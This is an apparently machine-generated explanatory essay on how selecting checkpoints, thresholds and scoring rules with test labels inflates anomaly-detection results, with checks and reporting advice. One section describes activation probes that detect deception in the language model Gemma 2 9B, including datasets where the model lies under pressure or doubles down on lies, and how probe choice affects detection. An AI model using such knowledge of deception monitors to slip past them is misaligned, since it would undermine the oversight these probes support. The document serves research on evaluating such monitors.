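Lu and Yan ran three checks to find the source of the gain from selecting with test labels. They used eight of the nine datasets, leaving out the largest because of the compute it required. On these eight, selecting with test labels raised the score by 5.32 points over the last checkpoint, averaged over three training seeds.

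For the first check, they shuffled the test labels 200 times, keeping the number of anomalies the same. Shuffled labels are unrelated to the graphs, so no checkpoint can be truly better than another. They then subtracted the last AUROC in each run from the highest. The average gain was 3.80 points, 71% of the real gain, which shows that choosing a checkpoint with test labels can add several points even when none is truly better. Luck may account for less than 71% of the real gain, for two reasons. The check took the maximum over the whole run, whereas UB-GOLD's rule stops after 30 evaluations without improvement, so 3.80 is an upper limit on what shuffled labels would give under that rule. Luck also has less influence on which checkpoint wins when some really are better.

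The second check applies the choice of epoch to another training run. Lu and Yan trained each detector with three random seeds. They found the epoch at which one run had its highest test AUROC and then, in another run, compared the checkpoint from that epoch with the last checkpoint. The gain was 2.55 points, about half of the original gain. The other 2.77 points didn't carry over, but some of them may still reflect a real improvement, because an epoch can give a good checkpoint in one run and not in others.

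In the third and most direct check, Lu and Yan split each test set in half at random, chose the checkpoint on one half and measured its AUROC on the other, with 200 splits per run. The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 2.86 points (0.88 to 4.94). Choosing the checkpoint on the half used to measure AUROC, as UB-GOLD's rule would, added another 3.64 points (1.70 to 5.64). Of the total gain of 6.50 points, therefore, 2.86 carry over to new graphs.

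The total is larger than on the full test sets because half a test set gives noisier scores. One of the halves had only 40 graphs, of which 31 or 32 were anomalies. With so few graphs, the AUROC of random guessing has a standard deviation of about 11 points.

The averages hide large differences between detectors:

| Detector | Gain from test labels in the same run | Gain after transfer to another seed | Gain on the other half of the test set | Extra gain from choosing on the reporting half |
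|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGNET | 3.37 | −2.69 | −1.45 | 6.33 |
| CVTGAD | 5.43 | 1.32 | 1.56 | 5.06 |
| GOOD-D | 4.35 | −0.83 | 0.28 | 6.34 |
| OCGTL | 3.63 | 3.02 | 1.36 | 3.53 |
| InfoGraph-IF | 10.13 | 7.15 | 8.44 | 3.04 |
| Average of 12 | 5.32 | 2.55 | 2.86 | 3.64 |

InfoGraph-IF tends to get worse late in training, so an operator with some labelled graphs could stop earlier and keep most of the gain from choosing a checkpoint with test labels. SIGNET's gain seems to be luck, so an operator who chose its checkpoint with her own labelled graphs would probably do no better than with the last one, and couldn't expect to reach SIGNET's score under test labels.

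Even the 2.86 points that carry over require labels, but they suggest that better checkpoints exist and that a better label-free rule might find some of them. Such rules have done poorly so far. Lu and Yan cite a 2023 study in which internal measures of a detector's quality did not significantly beat random choice. In their pilot experiments, none of six other rules beat selection using held-out normal data on average.

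### Settings and seeds

Lu and Yan isolated the effect of tuning settings with test labels by always choosing checkpoints with held-out normal data. The tuned settings scored 1.53 points (0.64 to 2.42) higher than the defaults. Most detectors gained little, but OCGTL gained 8.76 points and a few did worse with tuning. When the anomalies came from another dataset, tuning brought no clear benefit.

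*Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* treats choosing settings with labels as leakage that causes performance to be severely overestimated. That description fits OCGTL much better than the average UB-GOLD detector. The 1.53 points also include whatever an operator could gain by tuning on her own labelled data, so they don't measure luck alone.

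Choosing among training seeds has the same effect as choosing among checkpoints. When Lu and Yan reported the best of three seeds instead of the average, the last-checkpoint score rose by 2.57 points.

### A larger gain in intrusion detection

In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) audited detectors that look for attacks in a graph of a computer's activity, whose nodes are programs, files and network connections. In four of the nine released implementations they inspected, the code used test labels directly to choose a model, checkpoint or threshold.

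They measured the effect of choosing the checkpoint with a score called attack detection precision (ADP), which runs from 0 to 1. An attack campaign counts as covered if the detector flags at least one of its nodes. ADP is the largest share of campaigns covered at each level of precision, averaged over all levels.

One study trained 40 models for each of four versions of a detector, 160 in all, and evaluated each model at seven checkpoints. Using the last checkpoint instead of the one with the best test ADP lowered the average ADP by 0.16 to 0.33, depending on the version. The ranking of the four versions stayed the same, but the drops differed by up to 0.17, so the ranking could have changed if the versions' scores had been closer.

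Moon and colleagues also checked whether some earlier checkpoint was generally better than the last. For each model, they picked the checkpoint with the best average score across the other 39 models of the same version. On average, this scored within 0.04 of the last checkpoint. Choosing by the model's own test score was better by 0.12 to 0.33. So hardly any of the gain carried over to other models, whereas about half did in the graph-level audit.

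ADP is probably a noisy score, since one attack node moving up the ranking can add a whole campaign to those detected. That would explain how choosing among only seven checkpoints could raise the score so much. But every comparison used the same test labels, so some models may really have been better at detecting these attacks at an earlier checkpoint. Telling these explanations apart would require choosing checkpoints on some attacks and reporting scores on others.

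Another comparison in the same audit is a warning about label-free rules. Moon and colleagues compared ten models with a simple linear encoder and ten with a graph neural network, using only the type of each node as input. When they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on harmless validation data, the neural network looked far better. With test labels or the last checkpoint, the two were much closer. The loss rule had picked the very first checkpoint for six of the ten linear models. (A bug also gave the linear encoder information it should not have had, so the experiment can't settle which encoder is better.)

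### When some labelled anomalies are available

In some applications the operator has a few labelled anomalies of one kind and wants the detector to find other kinds too. In *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors built for this task. Each was trained on 50 labelled anomalies of one kind, and a validation set held 30 more of the same kind. The detectors are meant for operators who have such labels, so an operator could choose the epoch with the highest validation AUROC. The alternative is to choose the epoch with the highest test score, which Hossain and colleagues believe is how the published scores were obtained.

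Choosing a checkpoint separately for each measure means that an AUROC and a precision-recall score in the same row of a results table can come from different epochs, in which case no single model has both scores.

The researchers wrote down 40 predictions before running the relevant experiments, and 12 turned out to be wrong. They used seven graphs for the full comparison and ten seeds for each detector. These are the average AUROC scores on four of the graphs, first with the epoch chosen by test labels and then with the epoch chosen on the validation set:

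| Graph | DEMO | NSReg | OUTPOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 88.8 / 77.4 | 87.6 / 79.3 | 87.0 / 79.1 |
| Computers | 77.8 / 72.7 | 83.7 / 78.5 | 85.1 / 77.1 |
| Yelp | 73.1 / 72.5 | 73.9 / 72.5 | 74.5 / 74.3 |
| T-Finance | 91.6 / 90.3 | 92.4 / 91.6 | 90.9 / 89.5 |

Switching from test labels to the validation rule moves DEMO from first place to last on Photo and puts NSReg ahead of OUTPOST on Computers. Across all seven graphs, OUTPOST and NSReg lead on three each under test labels, while NSReg leads on five under the validation rule. The validation rule, which Hossain and colleagues recommend, is therefore less favorable to their own detector, OUTPOST. The result on Photo is uncertain because the three detectors are within 2 points of each other under the validation rule, and their scores have standard deviations of 5 to 6 points across seeds.

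The gain from test labels varied greatly between graphs. For OUTPOST, it was 4.5 to 8.0 points on three small graphs where researchers had relabelled rare classes, such as an uncommon type of product, as anomalies, but only 0.2 to 1.4 points on three graphs with real fraud labels. Hossain and colleagues attribute the difference to how the benchmarks were built.

The gain from choosing checkpoints and settings with test labels instead of validation labels probably depends on whether both sets contain the same kinds of anomaly. The fraud graphs have only one kind, so the validation anomalies resemble the test anomalies and the validation score is a good guide. In the relabelled graphs, the test set also contains kinds that the validation set lacks. An operator whose real fraud keeps changing might therefore see a gain closer to the larger ones on the relabelled graphs. Graph size probably matters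 too, because two large relabelled graphs had gains of only 1.7 and 2.0 points.

Small differences between settings need the same caution. Hossain and colleagues tested a tuning rule that treats two settings as tied if their scores are within 0.2 points. Even with ten seeds, the standard error of the difference was larger than 0.2 points on all six graphs they tried, so the rule would often have selected a setting because of noise.

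### Picking a deception probe for each test set

An evaluator can also use test labels to choose between whole detectors. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this openly in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, with probes that detect deception from a language model's internal activations. They trained each probe to distinguish a model told to be honest from the same model told to deceive. They wrote separate instructions for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, concealment and overt lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets of responses from the model Gemma 2 9B.

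A probe with generic instructions had an average AUROC of 68.9, and a single probe chosen in advance on validation data reached 72.1. The oracle average was 79.7, obtained by running all the probes on each dataset and keeping the one that did best there. Choosing with test labels therefore scored 7.6 points higher than choosing in advance.

Some of that gap reflects real differences between the probes. Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. They report its rank on the second half but not its AUROC, so readers can't calculate how many of the 7.6 points would carry over.

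The answer probably varies by dataset. On one set, in which a prompt pressures the model to lie about facts it knows, the best probe raised the AUROC from 37.4 to 69.7, and the split selected the same probe in nine of ten repetitions. On a related set, in which the model has to double down on its lies, the best probe raised the score from 56.5 to 72.7. There the ranking of the probes in one half had a correlation of only 0.20 with the ranking in the other, so much more of the gain could be luck. (The first improvement also looks larger than it should. An AUROC of 37.4 is worse than guessing, and simply reversing that probe's scores would have given 62.6, though an operator would need labels to know that.)

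The probe chosen in advance may also be a weak comparison. Natarajan and colleagues chose it using 50 responses from each of three datasets, then tested it on all ten. They describe it as the best probe that doesn't use the 16 types. They might have found a better one, and narrowed the gap, if they had used a validation set that covered more kinds of deception or chosen from all the probes.

They argue that an operator could reach the higher score without test labels by deciding which type of deception to look for. To test this, they generated a dataset for each of the 16 types. The matching probe beat the generic one on 12 datasets but was among the top three probes on only eight. Knowing the type of deception therefore helps, but it doesn't reliably identify the best probe. The experiment also doesn't test the harder part of the operator's job, working out which type of deception her model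 is likely to engage in.

Natarajan and colleagues built a second oracle baseline by training probes on labelled responses from each dataset. These probes scored at least 99.3 on nine of the ten datasets. The probe chosen in advance closes 30% of the gap between the generic probe and the best probe for each dataset, but only about 10% of the gap between the generic probe and the probes trained on each dataset's labels.

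### Measuring the gain in a new evaluation

If the code saves every test item's score at every checkpoint, an evaluator can measure the selection gain without retraining. The split-half check then takes a few lines of code. It works for settings, seeds and whole detectors as well as checkpoints, as long as every candidate has scored the same items.

The two parts of the test set don't have to be equal. If an operator could afford to label 100 items, the evaluator can use 100 random test items to choose the checkpoint, report its score on the rest, and repeat this with many samples. The average gain over the last checkpoint is what those 100 labels would be worth to the operator. It can be negative, as it was for SIGNET, in which case the operator should use the last checkpoint and not pay for labels.

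## How oracle results get read as detector performance, and how to check

An oracle score does no harm as long as readers know what it is, but they may mistake it for detector performance for four reasons. Researchers may disclose one use of test labels but not another, and later papers then reuse their numbers. The released code may differ from the paper's description. The scoring rule may use labels to change what counts as a detection. Or researchers may omit the words "upper bound" when they repeat a figure in an abstract, chart or citation.

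### Partial disclosure and reuse

The developers of UB-GOLD, a graph-anomaly benchmark, disclosed that they had tuned settings on test data, and they explained during the paper's public review why they called the scores upper bounds. But their paper does not mention choosing checkpoints by test AUROC. Lu and Yan searched the conference paper, both preprint versions and the appendices for "epoch", "checkpoint", "early stopping", "patience" and "model selection", and found none.

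A reader who allowed for the disclosed tuning would have accounted for only about 1.5 points of the gain and missed the 4 to 5 points from choosing checkpoints. The benchmark's paper, *Unifying Unsupervised Graph-Level Anomaly Detection and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), justifies leaving labelled anomalies out of training on the grounds that they are "rarely available in real-world scenarios". An operator without labelled anomalies could not have done this tuning or chosen checkpoints this way.

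Later papers reused the scores. *GLASS* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that compares a neural network's representation of each graph with a short text description of the graph's structure. Of the 90 baseline scores that *GLASS* shares with UB-GOLD, 89 are identical, and the other is 88.03 instead of 89.92. On five datasets, the copied scores and the new ones measure opposite tasks, because UB-GOLD treats the more common class as the anomaly, while *GLASS* always treats the rarer class as the anomaly.

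Lu and Yan also examined 14 other code bases for graph-anomaly detectors. Eight used test labels to choose checkpoints or settings, and five showed no such use. The remaining one prints both the last and the best test result, and Lu and Yan couldn't determine which its paper reports. These counts don't show how common the practice is in the field, because Lu and Yan could inspect only released code, and they list ten other detectors that have none.

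Lu and Yan also make no claim about anyone's intent, or about whether the published figures came from the code they read. The second caveat is important for UB-GOLD. Its released program for one family of detectors matches scores to the wrong graphs, so its results stay close to chance. Yet the paper reports an AUROC of 75.3 for one of those detectors on one dataset. Lu and Yan reached only 47.7, even after fixing the bug and using test labels to search for the best settings. They infer, but cannot confirm, that the developers produced the 2024 numbers with a different copy of the code.

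The evidence is stronger for GLASS. Its released code uses test AUROC to choose the checkpoint, the weights for combining scores and the best of six scoring methods. On three datasets, Lu and Yan could reach the published values with that code only when they used test labels to choose the scoring method.

The warning sign is that the researchers explain how they chose the settings but don't say which checkpoint they tested. Baseline scores that match another paper's to the second decimal are a reason to check that paper for how they were obtained.

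### When the code differs from the paper

According to Moon and colleagues, the paper on the intrusion detector MAGIC describes setting the threshold by the false-positive rate on harmless data, which an operator could also do. The released evaluation code instead calculates precision and recall from the test labels and picks a threshold that reaches a target recall. For the CADETS dataset, the code fixes that target at 0.9976.

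Moon and colleagues evaluated the released model and five retrained ones on CADETS. Recall was 0.998 in all six runs, while precision ranged from 0.699 to 0.944, which works out to between about 760 and 5,500 false alarms. A threshold set on harmless data would have kept the number of false alarms much steadier and let recall vary. If a paper reports several runs, a reader can therefore spot a threshold chosen to hit a recall target without opening the code.

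The released model reproduces MAGIC's published result on CADETS, so the released code may well have produced that result. Moon and colleagues did not test the threshold that the MAGIC paper describes, so their audit does not show how much the recall target helped.

Lu and Yan found similar mismatches between papers and code for graph-anomaly detectors. The FGS-GLAD paper describes stopping training based on validation loss, but the code keeps the models with the best test AUROC. The LGKDE paper mentions a validation set that the code never creates.

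Test labels can also determine when training stops. ThreaTrace, another intrusion detector, uses a series of models, and its released program keeps retraining and pruning them until recall on the test set exceeds 0.8 and precision exceeds 0.7. A series that misses either threshold therefore never becomes the final detector, even though no single line of code picks the best checkpoint.

Such differences can arise innocently, since researchers may tidy their code before releasing it and others may change it later. In 2025, for example, an outside contributor changed how UB-GOLD's code prepares data after its developers had published their results. Lu and Yan reran two detectors on the earlier version and found that average scores moved by at most 0.22 points, so this change does not explain the gains they measured.

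### Credit for neighbouring nodes

ThreaTrace also shows how much a scoring rule can do. On CADETS it scored 357,173 nodes in a graph of the computer's activity. Its own label list marks 12,852 of them as part of an attack. The released models raised 994 alarms, and Moon and colleagues counted those alarms in two ways:

| | Exact matches only | With neighbourhood credit |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled nodes counted as detected | 7 | 12,847 |
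| False alarms counted | 987 | 843 |
| Total | 994 | 13,690 |
| Precision | 0.007 | 0.938 |

Neighbourhood credit, which is ThreaTrace's own scoring rule, makes two changes. If the detector misses a labelled node, the rule still counts the node as detected when it lies within two connections of a detected one. This adds 12,840 nodes that raised no alarm. The rule also ignores a false alarm within two connections of any labelled node, which removes 144 false alarms. The two fractions are

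**7 / 994 = 0.007**

**12,847 / (12,847 + 843) = 0.938**

The second figure is not the share of alarms that are real, because its denominator includes almost 14 times as many nodes as there were alarms. Labelled nodes make up 3.6% of all nodes, so 994 alarms placed at random would have hit about 36 of them, while ThreaTrace hit seven.

Giving some credit is reasonable because an analyst who investigates an alarm may find the attack one or two steps away. But in a graph like this, many harmless nodes are also close to an attack. Moon and colleagues compared false alarms from a different detector, Velox, with harmless nodes of the same type and a similar number of connections. On CADETS, 79% of the false alarms and 82% of the comparison nodes were within two steps of a labelled node. On another dataset, THEIA, the figures were 85% and 71%. Being near an attack is therefore weak evidence that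 an alarm was useful, and on CADETS it is no evidence.

Agreeing on a common set of labels would not make such scores comparable. Moon and colleagues recounted the same 994 alarms with a much shorter list of 46 attack nodes, from the detector Orthrus. Precision on exact matches rose slightly, from 0.007 to 0.009. With neighbourhood credit, it fell from 0.938 to 0.037. (Neither count shows which list is correct.)

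A reader can detect this kind of scoring by adding the reported true and false positives and comparing the total with the number of alarms. If the two differ, the scoring rule has added or removed alarms. The reader can't check this if a paper reports precision without the number of alarms.

### Point adjustment in ten steps

Point adjustment, the scoring rule from time-series anomaly detection, gives similar credit along a timeline. In this example, an anomaly lasts from step 4 to step 8, and the detector raises alarms at steps 2 and 7:

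| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | | | | × | × | × | × | × | | |
| Detector's alarms | | × | | | | | × | | | |
| Alarms after point adjustment | | × | | × | × | × | × | × | | |

Before the adjustment, one of the two alarms is correct and the detector has flagged one of the five anomalous steps, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/5 and F1 is 0.29. Because of the alarm at step 7, the adjustment counts all five anomalous steps as detected, which raises precision to 5/6, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.91.

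The improvement in recall is defensible because the operator did learn about the anomaly, but the improvement in precision is harder to defend. One of the operator's two alarms was false, yet the adjusted precision of 83% makes false alarms look rare. The longer the anomaly, the more the correct alarm counts relative to the false one.

This is why guessing does so well. A detector that flags one of the ten steps at random hits the anomaly half the time, and when it does, point adjustment gives it a perfect score. The earlier program that flags 1% of steps at random benefits in the same way. In a series of 10,000 steps with three anomalies of 300 steps each, its F1 would be about 0.02 without point adjustment and about 0.93 with it.

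Point adjustment is still in use, although Kim and colleagues exposed this problem in 2022 and researchers have since proposed the replacements that Lyu tested. *CRAFTIIF*, from 2026, applies it to a detector's F1 on at least one dataset. An evaluator who wants to reward a single timely alert can instead separately report the share of anomalies the detector caught at least once and the number of false alarms per day.

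### When the detector and the labels share a source

A scoring rule can also favour a detector without changing any of its alarms. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that turn a question into a database query. A program can estimate such a model's confidence by generating 50 queries for the same question, running them, and grouping those that return the same result. If most queries fall into one group, the model is probably right. Researchers usually run the queries on a single database and use the same database to judge whether the answer is correct.

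Two queries with different meanings can return the same result on one database by coincidence. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the usual single-database test with a stricter one that runs each query on several databases. They used each test both to group the queries and to judge the answers, with four confidence scores and four models. In all 16 combinations of score and model, the score looked better when the same test produced both the groups and the labels. Scores based only on the model's own probabilities did not show this pattern.

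Two SQL experts then judged the answers of two models without seeing either verdict. Measured against the stricter test's own labels, using that test to form the groups raised AUROC by eight or nine points on both models. Measured against the experts' labels, the gain was 7.0 points on one model and 1.5 on the other (95% interval −1.2 to 4.3). The method seems to help on at least one model, but using the same test both to form the groups and to label the answers would have overstated the gain.

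An operator with the database could compute any of these confidence scores, so these arms are deployable. The bias comes entirely from the choice of labels, and an evaluator can remove it by taking labels from a source the detector doesn't use.

### When the qualifier goes missing

An abstract usually has less room than a results section to explain how researchers obtained a score. The abstract of *GLASS* claims "the best average AUROC and rank" among recent detectors. It doesn't mention that nearly all the scores shared with UB-GOLD are that benchmark's upper bounds, or that the released code uses test labels to choose GLASS's own checkpoint. Lu and Yan report that the second version of the paper describes this part of the code as "legacy evaluation-driven selection". The second version also adds a separate experiment that always uses the last checkpoint.

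Similarly, *Learnable Kernel Density Estimation for Graphs* (2025), which introduced LGKDE, claims "superior performance" in anomaly detection in its conclusion. According to Lu and Yan, its baselines also come from UB-GOLD's test-tuned scores. Leaving out the qualifier would understate a new detector's result if its developers had made every choice without test labels, because the detector would have beaten a set of upper bounds. Readers can't assume this, because the released code for both new detectors uses test labels too.

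Numbers in an abstract can also mislead for reasons unrelated to oracles. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that some hallucination detectors lose up to 45.9% of their performance when a language model supplies the correctness labels instead of a word-overlap measure. The detector behind that figure fell from an AUROC of 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31% from its original score. The 45.9% comes from dividing the difference by the lower score. The finding is still serious because only the labels changed, but a reader would need the table to know how large the drop was.

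When an abstract reports a number with a phrase such as "up to", "best" or "achieves", it is worth finding that number in the results and reading the caption and surrounding text. If the number is quoted in a citation, readers need the original paper, since the citing paper may have copied only the score.

### When equal help is a fair defence

Researchers who disclose an oracle comparison can argue that every detector had the same help. The scores may all be too high, but the best detector is still the best. This is often true. The 160 models in Moon and colleagues' checkpoint study belong to two detectors, Orthrus and Velox, each trained 40 times on each of two datasets. These are their average scores for attack detection precision:

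| Dataset | Detector | Checkpoint chosen with test labels | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | Orthrus | 0.526 | 0.280 |
| CADETS | Velox | 0.334 | 0.179 |
| THEIA | Orthrus | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| THEIA | Velox | 0.755 | 0.423 |

Orthrus leads on CADETS and Velox leads on THEIA in both columns, although every score falls by roughly half. A reader could have used the oracle scores to choose the better detector for each dataset, but not to judge reliably whether either was good enough to use.

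However, giving every detector the same rule doesn't mean giving each the same amount of help. A detector whose score jumps around from one checkpoint to the next gains more from picking the best one. On a version of CADETS with the events in the right order, Orthrus drops from 0.72 to 0.32 without test labels, while a detector called NodLink drops only from 0.65 to 0.48 and overtakes it. (The result is uncertain, because NodLink's five runs ranged from 0 to 1.)

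Oracle selection also raises a detector's score more when there are more options to choose from. GLASS's own code can pick the best of six scoring methods as well as the best checkpoint. With that rule, GLASS averages 72.8 on Lu and Yan's nine datasets and ranks fourth among 30 methods. With UB-GOLD's rule, which chooses only the checkpoint, it averages 70.1 and ranks eighth.

Some methods have no checkpoints, so test labels can't be used to choose one. Lu and Yan's simple reference method, which combines statistics such as graph size, counts of small patterns and node labels, scores 62.1 whatever the selection rule. InfoGraph-IF looks clearly better when its checkpoint is chosen with test labels, scoring 69.5. It scores 64.1 with a checkpoint chosen on held-out normal graphs, and its last checkpoint scores 59.8, which is worse than the simple method. Readers most need a fair result when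 a neural network is compared with a simple baseline, and allowing both methods to use test labels can't provide one.

The defence therefore holds only if the researchers claim no more than a ranking, and if every detector had the same labels, scoring rule, definition of an anomaly and number of options to choose from. The lead must also exceed the difference in how much the detectors gain from selection. Compared with using the last checkpoint, choosing with test labels added 9.7 points to InfoGraph-IF and 4.0 to SIGNET, so a 3-point lead for InfoGraph-IF would not show that it is the better detector. Comparisons with copied baselines will rarely meet these conditions, since the researchers who ran the baselines and those who ran the new detector seldom made the same choices.

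### How to check a result

The checks below start with the paper and move on to the code. A reader without the code can do the first three.

1. Pick the number that supports the main claim and find out who produced it. If it is a copied baseline, compare it with the original table and check which class counts as anomalous in each paper. Copying can also spread plain mistakes: for one pair of datasets, the UB-GOLD paper gives the same detector 84.33 in one table and 44.33 in another.

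2. Search the paper for "threshold", "checkpoint", "epoch", "early stopping" and "validation". For each choice, write down which data the researchers used to make it. A sentence such as "we performed a grid search" doesn't answer the question unless it names the data and the measure. If the paper gives no answer, write "not stated" and don't assume either the best or the worst.

3. Look for patterns in the results. Recall that stays the same in every run suggests a threshold set on test labels. True and false positives that don't add up to the number of alarms suggest a scoring rule that gives extra credit.

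4. In the code, find the line that compares a score with the threshold and trace the threshold back to where the program sets it. If the program calculates it from test labels, as MAGIC's evaluator does, the result is an oracle score. Sometimes the trail ends at an unexplained constant. The intrusion detector Kairos has fixed daily cutoffs of this kind, and Moon and colleagues call their origin opaque instead of presuming that they came from test labels.

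5. Search the training loop for test metrics, and for variables with names like "best". Velox's code, for example, goes through every saved epoch and keeps the one with the highest test score. Then check which data each variable really contains. In UB-GOLD's code, the "validation" data are the test data, while GLASS has a scoring method with "test" in its name that uses only normal training graphs. If a detector trains only on normal data, any validation AUROC should raise suspicion, because calculating it requires anomalies from somewhere.

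Evaluating on the test set during training produces an oracle result only if the test metric affects which result the program reports. The code for the detector SEGO, for example, evaluates the test set repeatedly during training but always reports the last result.

6. Run the scorer on random alarms. Their precision should be close to the base rate, and their recall close to the share of items flagged. If they score much higher, labels are helping inside the scoring rule. This test takes a few minutes and would expose both point adjustment and neighbourhood credit.

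7. List the data that went into training, with dates, and look for any step that uses labels to clean them. MAGIC's training data include events recorded after the test period, and its program removes connections that touch labelled attack nodes. An operator could do neither. It also helps to feed the program a constant input and see what comes out. When Moon and colleagues did this with Velox, a value of 1.0 became 2.0 or 1.5 depending on how many connections a node had, although its developers had described the model as using only fixed attributes of each node. That was a bug and involved no labels, but it gave the detector information that its description excludes.

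8. Note the exact version of the code and give a separate verdict for the threshold, the checkpoint, the scorer and the inputs: uses test labels, does not use them, or cannot be established. To find out whether the code produced the published figures, run it with and without the suspect step and see which version matches them. Even a match is only evidence, so a reviewer should put the question to the authors before calling the result an oracle score.

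## How to report oracle and deployable arms side by side

Readers would need few of these checks if evaluators stated what each arm received and kept oracle results separate from deployable ones. The first step is naming the arms, because people copy the names into slides and citations without the paragraph that explains them.

### Names and labels

A name should say what the arm receives:

| Unclear name | Clearer name |
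|---|---|
| Ours (best) | Detector, threshold chosen on test labels |
| Ours (tuned) | Detector, settings chosen on 100 labelled validation items |
| Upper bound | True labels used as the verdict |
| Supervised oracle | Classifier trained on labelled examples from the test source |

The oracle arm's name should also specify which labels it uses, if the field has more than one kind. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish two criteria for hallucination in a chatbot's answer. Under the stricter one, an answer is a hallucination if it contains anything the reference answer doesn't support. Under the other, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific false claim. A chatbot that gives the right name and adds a correct date missing from the reference has hallucinated under the first criterion but not the second. "Human labels for factual correctness" is therefore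 a better name than "true labels".

Next to each arm's name, the evaluator should list where the arm used ground-truth labels and whether an operator would have those labels when deciding. A single word such as "unsupervised" isn't enough, because it describes only the training.

The entry for the threshold should include the size of the calibration sample. Moon and colleagues studied intrusion detectors that raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds the highest one in a harmless validation period. When they kept the model and test scores fixed but set the threshold on smaller random subsets of the validation data, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to as many as 464. If harmless scores behave the same way in validation and testing, a harmless test item exceeds the highest of N validation scores with probability 1/(N + 1), so choosing N also sets the false-positive rate, perhaps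 without the evaluator noticing.

When the evaluator has inherited a setting from other people's code and doesn't know how they chose it, the honest entry is "not established".

### The headline and the layout of the table

The figure in the abstract and every comparison that supports the main claim should come from a deployable arm. This includes ablations, which remove one component of a detector to see what it contributes. Hossain and colleagues removed pseudo-labelling, in which their detector trains on its own confident guesses, together with a filter on those guesses. On the Photo graph, this lowered AUROC by 3.8 points when they chose the epoch by test score, but by only 1.5 points when they chose it on validation data, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suggest that a component can look useful under test-label selection partly because it makes training less stable,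 which gives the evaluator more high scores to pick from.

Oracle rows belong in a separate block, without ranks or bold type, under a heading that identifies them as using test labels. Some careful papers are less strict. Hossain and colleagues bold the best score under each selection rule, including the one that uses test labels. Lu and Yan sort their main table by a label-free score but also print ranks for the test-selected score. Both papers make the selection rule clear, but a bold oracle score is easy to cite as if the method had won a fair comparison.

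*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) gives an example in which the apparent winner depends on how settings are chosen. Its test suite, DomainBed, trains image classifiers on some kinds of picture, such as photographs and sketches, and tests them on another, such as cartoons. The paper compares ordinary training with eight specialised methods, including invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that work equally well in all the training sets. When settings were chosen on held-out pictures of the training kinds, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%. When settings were chosen on pictures of the test kind, IRM averaged 69.2% and ordinary training 68.9%.

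The reversal comes from one of the seven datasets, a synthetic set of coloured digits. On that dataset, selecting models with the test labels raised IRM from 51.8% to 70.2%, but raised ordinary training only from 52.0% to 58.5%. On the other six, ordinary training is ahead on average under both rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz print the results in three separate blocks, one for each selection rule, so readers can see how the choice of rule affects each dataset.

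### A worked table

In this hypothetical example, a language model answers 2,000 questions and gets 1,600 right. A detector flags answers that look wrong, and the model answers those questions again. The second attempt corrects half of the flagged wrong answers and makes half of the flagged correct ones wrong. The evaluator collects a second answer to every question in advance, so the arms differ only in which second answers they use.

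The operator has 1,000 correct answers from last month and sets the threshold to flag 5% of them. This month's questions are different, and the detector flags 12% of the correct answers to them.

| Arm | Label access | Source of the threshold | Recall | Realised false-positive rate | Correct at the end | Gain over no detector, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector, every first answer kept | None | None | 0% | 0% | 80.0% | – |
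| Detector, threshold set on last month's answers | 1,000 answers that reviewers found correct | 5% of those answers flagged | 70% | 12% | 82.2% | 2.2 (0.7 to 3.7) |
| *Rows below use test labels and are not deployable* | | | | | | |
| Same detector, threshold set on test labels | Which test answers are correct | 5% of the correct test answers flagged | 60% | 5% | 84.0% | 4.0 (2.8 to 5.2) |
| True labels used as the verdict | All test labels | None | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0 (8.7 to 11.3) |

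In the second row, the detector flags 280 wrong answers and 192 correct ones. The second attempt corrects 140 of the wrong answers but changes 96 of the correct ones to wrong, for a net gain of 44 questions, or 2.2 points. Keeping every first answer is the right baseline because using every second answer would lower accuracy to 50%.

### The gap and its interval

The table suggests that a better threshold would add 1.8 points. To find out how certain that is, the evaluator should look only at the questions on which the two arms end differently. There are 76 of these. The arm with the test-label threshold is right on 56 of them and the deployable arm on 20:

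**gap = (56 − 20) / 2,000 = 1.8 points**

**standard error = √(56 + 20 − 36²/2,000) / 2,000 = 0.43 points**

The 95% interval for the gap between the arms runs from 0.9 to 2.7 points. If the evaluator ignored the pairing and treated the arms as separate samples of 2,000 questions, the interval would run from −0.5 to 4.1, and the gap could be mistaken for noise.

When training varies from run to run, the run is the unit of analysis. Moon and colleagues calculated the difference between the two checkpoints within each of 40 trained models and resampled those differences 2,000 times. For the detector Orthrus on the CADETS dataset, this gave a gap of 0.245 in attack detection precision, with an interval from 0.178 to 0.323.

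The evaluator should state which units were resampled, because the choice affects the width of the interval. Lu and Yan resampled their nine datasets, using the same draw for every selection rule, and found that selecting with test labels added between 3.32 and 4.79 AUROC points over selecting on held-out normal graphs. When they also resampled their 12 detectors, the interval widened to between 2.92 and 5.36 because it then allowed for similar detectors as well as the ones tested.

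The number of runs matters too. Hossain and colleagues point out that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common test for paired results, can't give a p-value below 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ with n pairs. With five seeds, the minimum is 0.0625, so even a detector that does better on every seed misses the usual 5% level. With ten seeds, the minimum is about 0.002.

If the oracle arm takes the highest test score from a set of checkpoints that includes the deployable arm's, the gap between the arms can't be negative. In that case, an interval above zero is useful only for showing how large the gap is.

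The evaluator should also say which conditions for a true upper bound hold. In the invented table, 90.0% is a true limit for this way of retrying answers, provided the labels are correct, because no detector can do better than flagging every wrong answer and no correct ones. The 84.0% is not a limit even for this detector, because the evaluator chose the detector's threshold to reach a false-positive rate of 5%, and a stricter threshold might give higher accuracy.

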